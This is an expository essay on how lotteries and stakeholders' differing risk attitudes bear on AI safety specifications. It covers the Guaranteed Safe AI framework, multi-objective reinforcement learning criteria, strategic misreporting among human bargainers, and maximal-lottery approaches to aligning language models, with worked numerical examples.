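*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) offers a more concrete setting than the example of policies X and Y, which included little detail about the AI system itself. It proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it fails to. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover traffic, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules about safe and lawful driving.

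Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. ARIA, a British public research funder, built a £59 million programme around this approach. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists among the open problems "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable. One suggestion is to use multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from several separate rewards, to find a policy that implements the bargaining solution.

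ARIA (2025) has since announced that it had dropped the programme's planned machine-learning strand and would extend its verification tools to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann keeps bargaining as an open challenge and adds that designers may have only partial information about the stakeholders' attitudes to risk. Bargaining theory without expected utility addresses this problem, but in ARIA's plans, applying it to safety specifications is still future work.

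### Where would a lottery come in?

Stakeholders could draw one policy at random before deployment and install it permanently, or have the system randomise each time it acts. Even a policy without deliberate randomness is in effect a lottery, because its effects on the world are uncertain. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that most AI systems also give varying outputs, whether or not anyone has consulted the stakeholders.

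Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising. A bargaining solution such as Nash's, which maximises a product, therefore has to be converted before it can serve as a specification. The stakeholders could first work out their agreement and then specify its result, for example that each of them must get an expected utility of at least 0.6.

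### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a policy produces one return for each objective, and a scoring function f combines the returns into a single number. If the returns are random, the designer can average them before or after combining them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two criteria:

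- the score of the expected outcome, f(E[R₁], E[R₂])
- the expected score, E[f(R₁, R₂)]

The criteria agree if f is a weighted sum, but not if it is the Nash product. For example, an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) has an expected outcome of (5, 5), which has a product of 25. But the product is 0 whichever outcome occurs, so the expected score is 0.

The Nash solution follows the first criterion, because it multiplies the parties' expected utilities. The second treats the product as the group's utility function, so a group that uses it obeys the independence axiom and gains nothing from randomising. An engineer who chooses one of these criteria as a training objective therefore takes a side in the dispute over whether groups should want to randomise.

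According to the *Practical Guide*, the choice should depend on how often the policy will run. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if early days make up for it, so the expected outcome matters most. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every journey to go well. The single outcome also matters to a patient who may be able to choose a treatment only once. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme case where one policy's average return is 50 per cent higher than another's on both objectives, but it scores zero every time it runs.

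Neither criterion fits pessimists, who do not value their own prospects by the average. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) generalises both by replacing the average with other measures of risk. For bargaining, we can calculate what each party's prospect is worth to that party, then multiply the results. With w(p) = p², a half chance of 10 is worth 2.5 to each party, so the product for the first lottery in the table is 6.25.

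| Criterion | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | Coin flip between X and Y | Z for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the expected outcome | 25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Expected score | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Product of the pessimists' values | 6.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Only the first criterion ranks the coin flip above the sure compromise Z. A designer who trains a system on the expected outcome will therefore choose a lottery that both pessimists like less than Z.

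### Why a guaranteed average is not enough

Suppose the specification requires an expected utility of at least 0.5 for each stakeholder. The coin flip meets this requirement, but a pessimist with w(p) = p² prefers Z.

A guaranteed average utility sets a lower bound on what a lottery is worth to a pessimist, someone with a convex w. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the average is m, the worst lottery for a pessimist gives 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, and is worth w(m). With w(p) = p², an average of 0.6 guarantees the pessimist only 0.36, and guaranteeing 0.5 would require an average of about 0.71.

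The verifier can give a better guarantee by bounding the whole distribution of utility. A lower bound on the probability of exceeding each level of utility gives a lower bound on a prospect's rank-dependent value for any increasing weighting function w. For the coin flip, the verifier could certify that each stakeholder gets a utility of at least 0.2 for certain and 1 with probability at least one half. Each stakeholder could then apply their own weights to the same certificate.

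Safety engineers already describe risks in this way. A societal risk curve shows how often accidents may kill more than a given number of people, and ARIA's 2024 call proposes adapting such curves to high-stakes AI. There are also tools for checking more than averages. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work that built risk measures into formal specifications for planning and control.

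If the only question is whether the system meets its specification, stakeholders need only a bound on the probability of failure, but they may disagree about how low to set it. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that each stakeholder wants the system to be worth at least 0.99. An expected-utility maximiser accepts a failure probability of at most 1 per cent. Someone who weights the probability of success p by w(p) = p² accepts at most about 0.5 per cent, and someone with w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) accepts at most 0.01 per cent. *Optimization under uncertainty* (2025) argues that people with the same data but different attitudes to risk can rationally favour contradictory policies, so they should state openly how they measure uncertainty.

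Errors in the world model increase the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then also meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 per cent and n = 1,000, this bound is about 90.5 per cent, and a pessimist with w(p) = p² gives it a weight of only 0.82.

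Some uncertainties, such as how people will react to the system, have no reliable probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every one. This produces a worst-case guarantee, which suits stakeholders with maxmin preferences as long as the world model includes every possibility they take seriously.

### Why is it harder to search for an agreement?

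The *Practical Guide* explains that, under expected utility, a system that is allowed to randomise can keep only the policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives, and then mix them. This shortcut eliminates Z, because whatever the weights, either X or Y has a weighted sum of at least 0.6, while Z has 0.5. Eliminating Z does no harm to expected-utility maximisers, who prefer the coin flip, but it removes the option that pessimists with w(p) = p² both prefer.

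When the parties are pessimists, the search should discard a policy only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This usually leaves more candidates, and the system still has to evaluate mixtures of them separately.

Searching by small improvements also becomes unreliable. With expected utility and a convex feasible set, the Nash product has a single peak, so such a search will approach it. With w(p) = p², a search that starts from a coin slightly biased towards X or Y ends at whichever outcome the coin favours.

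Planning one step at a time can fail too, even without pessimism. Many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into what the system has gained so far and the value of the best continuation. The *Practical Guide* notes that this split is invalid for expected scores when the scoring function is not linear. For example, suppose the system chooses between X and Y twice, the utilities add up, and it chose X the first time. Choosing X again gives totals of (2, 0.4), with a product of 0.8, while choosing Y gives (1.2, 1.2), with a product of 1.44. X and Y tie if the system considers only the second round, so it has to keep a record of what each stakeholder has already received.

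### One draw or many?

A pessimist's objection to the coin flip weakens if the system tosses the coin repeatedly. Suppose each stakeholder's utility is the average over several independent draws between X and Y. With two draws, it is 1 with probability 1/4, 0.6 with probability 1/2, and 0.2 with probability 1/4. With w(p) = p², this is worth

0.2 + 0.4·w(¾) + 0.4·w(¼) = 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.45,

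compared with 0.4 for a single draw. As the number of draws grows, the average becomes more predictable and its value approaches 0.6.

| Number of draws | Value to each pessimist | Product of the pessimists' values | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Two draws are enough to raise the product just above that of X or Y, and both pessimists slightly prefer five draws to Z. The expected Nash product of the averaged utilities (last column) approaches 0.36, the score of the expected outcome, so the choice between the two criteria matters less when the system makes the same decision many times.

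These figures apply only if stakeholders judge the series as a whole and the draws are independent. Someone who considers the tosses separately will value each one at 0.4. If a developer draws one policy and installs it in every copy of a system, a million uses still depend on a single draw. Even when the draws are independent, a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions gets close to the average, while a user who asks it one important question gets a single draw.

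Repetition does not help when one bad outcome ends the series. If each use of a policy has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding one over 100 uses is about 37 per cent. The *Practical Guide* gives the example of managing a reservoir with a random policy that sometimes opens the dam gates and floods the town below. It argues that nobody should consider such a policy, however good its other outcomes are.

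If the stakeholders can foresee a long series of similar decisions, they can have the system alternate between X and Y instead of using a lottery. Lotteries are most useful for one-off decisions, which is also when pessimists like them least.

### Can an arbitrator find out how people feel about risk?

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a stakeholder can gain by being the only one who pretends to be a pessimist. Suppose that both stakeholders maximise expected utility and Z is available. If only the first pretends to have w(p) = p², the first stakeholder's true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.69 and the second's falls to 0.51. If both pretend, the arbitrator chooses Z, and each gets 0.5.

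Economists usually simplify such problems with the revelation principle. Under this principle, a designer who can achieve a result through some procedure can also achieve it by asking people directly for their private information, in a way that makes honesty each person's best choice when the others are honest. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) showed that the principle can fail for people who follow cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model in which people weight probabilities differently for gains and losses.

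In their example, a designer wants to toss a fair coin between two risky options, a and b, unless one of two people has an enormous preference for a third option, c. People with mild preferences value c at 5.816. If the designer simply asks for their preferences, an honest answer is worth at most 5.799 to them, so they pretend to have the enormous preference and get c.

The designer can solve this by letting people with mild preferences toss a private coin before they answer. They report the result, which influences the choice between a and b. The overall chances stay the same, but each person now knows which option is more likely before answering. This raises the value of an honest answer to 5.824, slightly more than the value of c. Phade and Anantharam generalise this into a procedure in which a mediator sends each person a private message before asking for their preferences. This restores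 a form of the revelation principle.

A similar problem can arise in a simple vote between the coin flip and Z. Suppose the arbitrator chooses the flip only if both stakeholders vote for it, and otherwise chooses Z. Under expected utility, neither stakeholder has a reason to lie, because a vote for the flip makes a difference only if the other also votes for it. But a stakeholder with w(p) = p^1.3 can have a reason to lie. They prefer the flip, which is worth 0.525 to them, to Z, which is worth 0.5. If they think the other is equally likely to vote either way, a vote for the flip gives them a quarter chance of X, a half chance of Z and a quarter chance of Y. If they judge this as a single lottery, it is worth only 0.489 to them, so they vote for Z.

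This stakeholder votes for the flip only if they think the other is at least about 71 per cent likely to vote for it too. Two such stakeholders could therefore both vote against an agreement they both prefer. Voting in turn would help, because the second voter would know whether the first had accepted the flip.

Phade and Anantharam assume that the designer controls the outcome, whereas bargainers can also refuse to agree. Their examples are carefully constructed, and we cannot infer from them how often the problem would occur in practice. But given these examples, a designer cannot assume that a questionnaire is as good as any other procedure.

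Partial information may still be enough to choose between specific options. To tell whether stakeholders with rank-dependent preferences prefer the flip to Z, the arbitrator only needs to know whether w(½) is above 0.375, not the rest of the weighting function.

### Lotteries in alignment research

Alignment researchers already use lotteries to combine people's preferences, but mostly by counting votes. Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict the answers, and then train the language model to get a high reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes aiming instead for a maximal lottery, the random choice that no other lottery beats in a majority comparison.

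One experiment compared the standard training method with training towards a maximal lottery, using Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, and 2,048 artificial comparisons between colours. In one simulated population, three out of five people preferred blue to red and red to green, while the other two preferred red to green and green to blue. The model trained with the standard method answered "red" almost every time, although a majority preferred blue. When the experimenters removed green from the options, it switched to blue. The model trained towards the maximal lottery answered "blue" in both cases.

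In another population, each colour lost to one of the others by two votes to one. The standard method settled arbitrarily on green, while the alternative produced each colour about a third of the time.

People compare only definite responses in this method, so the data don't record their attitudes to lotteries. But the underlying theory assumes, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain, that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers any mixture of the two to the worse one. The stakeholder with w(p) = p^1.3 violates this assumption, because they prefer the flip to Z but prefer Z to an even mixture of the flip and Z.

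This can lead to a choice that everyone rejects. Suppose the three people in the cycle value their favourite colour at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last at 0, and each values a fourth colour, grey, at 0.4. Grey loses to every other colour by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery still gives red, blue and green a third each. An expected-utility maximiser values this lottery at 0.5 and prefers it to grey. A pessimist with w(p) = p² values it at only 0.28, so three such pessimists would all rather have grey for certain.

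This objection is weaker for a model that answers the same people many times, since their average results become predictable. It is stronger if developers use the method to make a single choice, such as which policy to install. The rule also randomises less often than its name suggests. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the lottery gives a single response all the probability if that response beats every other by a majority. But adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, no matter how close the copy is.

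*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the same rule to comparisons between AI models and finds that the result depends on who judges them. In its illustration, one model beats all the others among English speakers, so the rule chooses that model with certainty. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists random choice alongside equal weighting, consensus and helping the worst-off group, and stresses that each reflects different moral priorities.

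Another approach is to decide which options are acceptable and leave the final choice open. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society could do this. Markus Brill, one of its co-authors, also leads a team on aggregating safety preferences that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds. In the paper, each person reports how much they like every option and which ones they approve of. One rule lets a group block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options they all like better is large enough. For a group that makes up half the population, that share must exceed one half.

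Suppose two stakeholders must choose among policies X, Y and Z. One likes X best and Y least, and the other likes Y best and X least. Each can block their least favourite option because they prefer two of the three options to it, so only Z remains. If X and Y are the only options, neither stakeholder can block anything, and someone still has to choose between them.

The rule also works for continuous sets of options, so the stakeholders could apply it to all the lotteries between X and Y. If each disapproves of any lottery that gives their own policy less than a 50% chance, they can each block all such lotteries, and only the fair coin remains. The result is the same for any continuous weighting function, because the rule uses only each stakeholder's ranking of these lotteries, and each always prefers a higher chance of their own policy.
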